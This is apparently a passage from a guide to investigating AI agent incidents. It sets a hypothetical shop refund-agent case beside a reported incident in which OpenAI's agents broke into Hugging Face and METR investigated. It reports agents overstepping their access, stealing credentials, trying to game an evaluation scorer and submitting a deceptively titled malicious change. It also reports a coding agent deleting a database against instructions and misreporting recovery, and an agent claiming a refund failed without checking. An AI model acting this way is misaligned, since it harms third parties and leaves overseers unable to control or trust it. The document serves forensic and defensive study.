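The investigators also have to establish whose request led to each call. Tuesday's log contains 15 refund calls that the gateway blocked, all from one customer account that was asking for money on other people's orders. These calls point to a customer who was trying to cheat and are unrelated to the double payments, but someone who looked only at instance numbers might take them for another sign of a faulty agent.

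Evidence from the victim's side may not show how many agents were involved. Hugging Face describes the intruder in its summary as "the agent", but with the transcripts, METR could count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

Names that agents choose for themselves can mislead investigators. METR at first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of a joint project. On its third visit, it learned that this was an agent's name and that a second agent with the same task had adopted a version of it. Operators should therefore assign each agent an identifier that the agent can't change.

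Instructions also passed from agent to agent. In nine of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, an agent was working on assignments that came directly or indirectly from that second PHASEONE. If the shop's photo agent told its refund agent to pay a customer, the investigators would need a record of that instruction as well as the customer's request.

### The agent's account and the receipts

In the 112 sessions, the agent told the customer that the shop had refunded the price of the item, such as $35. The receipts show refunds of twice that amount, but the agent honestly reported what it could see. In the eight others, the agent wrote that the first refund had failed, without having looked anything up. The gateway and the payment service had both recorded that refund as a success.

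Jason Lemkin, a software investor, ran into a similar problem in July 2025 while building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. By his account at the time, the agent admitted the deletion but told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

The agent's confession was accurate, but it wrongly said the data could not be recovered, so an admission of fault is no reason to trust the rest of an account. Lemkin could check the claim about recovery by trying the rollback. An operator who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

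Outside evidence shows actions better than motives. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the evaluation, and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought most of them wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR's figures are consistent with both explanations. AI agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' runs were the main motive for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

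### How two companies found that they had the same incident

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI's internal alert came two days later. Its staff traced files that the agents had stored outside the company to an account on a storage service run by another firm, which the report calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one.

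The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some of them in public places, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Two unrelated attackers would be very unlikely to both leave all of these traces.

The shop may one day need to match its records with a courier's or a bank's in the same way, so it should log what outsiders would see: the network addresses its agents use, the outside accounts they write to, and a hash of every credential. Two companies can then compare hashes without showing each other the credentials. This is safe only for long random credentials, because someone could work out a short one from its hash.

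### Testing causes by running sessions again

The timeline suggests two causes, and the shop can test both in a copy of the system that makes no real payments.

To investigate the 112 sessions, engineers replace the payment service with a stand-in that makes the payment but sends no reply. The program pays twice in all 100 runs, 50 with the old instructions and 50 with the new ones. It never pays twice when each repeated call carries the same request key as the original. The new instructions therefore did not cause these double payments, and the shop can prevent them by adding the key.

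For the other eight, they run each session 25 times with the old instructions and 25 times with the new ones:

| Instructions | Runs | Runs with a second refund |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 4 |
| New | 200 | 46 |

The new text includes the sentence "If the money has not arrived, make sure the customer gets it." This wording seems to have caused most of the second refunds, but about 4 of the 46 would probably have happened anyway. On these figures, the new text accounts for about seven of the eight payments, though nobody can identify which ones.

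A rerun is a fair test only if everything else stays the same. The engineers should feed the agent the tool results stored on Tuesday instead of calling the database again, because prices and orders may have changed since. They also need the same version of the model. If the provider has withdrawn that version, a rerun shows how the new model behaves, which helps engineers prevent future incidents but is weak evidence about what happened on Tuesday.

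METR couldn't run this kind of test on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they had written, without being able to change the conditions and watch what happened.

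### What stays unknown

A report should list the questions that the evidence leaves open, so that readers don't assume something didn't happen just because the report doesn't mention it. METR's long list includes why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, whether and how the agents used the administrator credentials they obtained on 13 July, and whether any falsified tool calls were too subtle for its search to find.

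METR had earlier published a list of what an investigation like this could cover. The scope it agreed with OpenAI left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions, and how training had produced the behaviour. The review period also ended on 13 July, although the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems until the 19th.

The shop's list would be shorter. Its logs don't show why the payment service was slow that morning, or whether the 15 blocked calls came from the account's owner or from someone who had taken over the account.

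### The same case with the failures deleted

Now suppose someone deletes every record of a failed or blocked call before the investigators make their copy. This removes the 300 time-outs and the 15 blocked refunds but leaves the successful calls and the receipts.

| Question | With the full log | With the failures deleted |
|---|---|---|
| How many customers were paid twice? | 120, at a cost of $4,200 | The same, from the receipts |
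| What made the second payment? | The program in 112 cases, the model in eight | The model in eight cases; no record for the rest |
| Why did the program pay again? | It got no reply and repeated the call | Only indirect evidence |
| How often does a time-out hide a payment? | 112 times in 300, or 37% | No estimate |
| Did anyone try to get other people's refunds? | Yes, 15 times from one account | No sign of it |

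Someone in a hurry could easily misread the log. It now contains eight double payments with complete records, all made by the model under the new instructions. Another 112 sessions have two receipts but only one call, which looks like the use of a stolen credential. The shop might withdraw the new instructions and replace the credential, but leave the real fault in place until the next time the payment service is slow.

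A careful investigator could work out part of what happened. The extra receipts still carry the trace identifiers of real sessions, and in each pair the second payment follows the first by about ten seconds. That interval suggests a program set to repeat calls after ten seconds rather than an intruder, who would have no reason to keep to it. The engineers could confirm this with a rerun.

They could not recover the 15 blocked attempts. No money moved, so the payment service has no receipts for them, and the customer account looks like any other. The records of the 188 harmless time-outs are also gone. Without them, the shop can't tell how often a time-out hides a payment, which it needs to know to decide whether to check old time-outs for more losses.

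The published hashes would reveal that entries were missing, but not their contents. An investigator who knew of the gap could report that it is unknown whether any attempts were blocked, instead of reporting that none were. If the logging program had been set to discard failed calls before they reached the log, the hashes would not reveal a gap. Operators should therefore never drop failed calls to save storage.

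### When AI agents do the reading

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so METR used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyze the attackers' log, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents did in hours what would usually take days.

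Safety filters hindered both teams. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. METR had trouble with similar filters until OpenAI let it use a version of the model without them. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

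METR says its AI readers were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the error went unnoticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding title, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another reader to review the summary, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

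GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't notice any reader lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. An operator can avoid this conflict by using a model from a different family, or at least by having one check a sample. The shop should also require a record number for every claim in an AI reader's summary, so that a person can look up the record.

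*Failure attribution* is the narrower task of finding which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the first benchmarks for it, using failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not reliable enough for practical use either.

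Those models are now several generations old, and current ones can be much better at part of the job. In METR's test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact tool call in transcripts millions of tokens long, which the systems of early 2025 could not have done. However, the two tests measure different skills. Who wrote a message is a fact that a person can confirm in a minute, whereas naming the decisive error requires judging what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. METR found that AI agents often show poor judgement in this kind of analysis.

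The benchmark's definition suggests a way to check these tools' answers. If an AI reader flags step 12 as the decisive error, engineers can correct that step and rerun the rest of the session several times. If the agent still fails in most runs, the reader was probably wrong. Even a tool that is often wrong can save time if it produces a short list of steps to test this way.

### What to give an outside investigator

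Proposals differ on what operators should do. The auditability list by Bengio and colleagues covers what each trace should contain, and Hugging Face's advice covers the means to read it. METR asked for enough data to judge whether its set of transcripts was complete, which neither the list nor the advice mentions.

OpenAI didn't agree to this at once. On 3 August, METR sent it a proposal for broader datasets. OpenAI replied that these would take substantial additional time to assemble, and METR went ahead with what it had. After the second visit had shown how much was missing, METR sent a new proposal on 13 August, and OpenAI agreed to most of it the next day. The shop could save an investigator those ten days by preparing the following:

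| Item | What METR had | What the shop could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Two selections, the first of them too narrow | A list of all sessions, and the rule behind any selection |
| Times | Approximate start and end of each run | The time of every call, and the measured clock errors |
| Outside records | Whatever OpenAI supplied on request | Receipts sent directly by the payment service |
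| Reruns | No access to the main model | The same model version, both sets of instructions and the stored tool results |
| People | Conversations with nine researchers | The engineers who changed the instructions and set the time-out |
| Computing | Free credits, and usage limits that OpenAI raised tenfold | A tested model that will read the records without blocking them |

The receipts should come straight from the payment service because an investigator who gets every record from the shop can check only whether those records agree with one another. METR relied on OpenAI in this way for most of its data, though it could compare that data with the timeline Hugging Face published.

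The terms of an investigation matter as much as the data. METR took no payment apart from the credits, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. In return, METR could state whether the removals affected its conclusions, and it says they didn't, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

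An investigator who depends on the company's goodwill will always feel some of this pressure. The shop can reduce it by signing an agreement with an auditor before anything goes wrong. The agreement should specify what the auditor may see, how quickly the shop must supply it, and which parts of the final report the shop may not remove.
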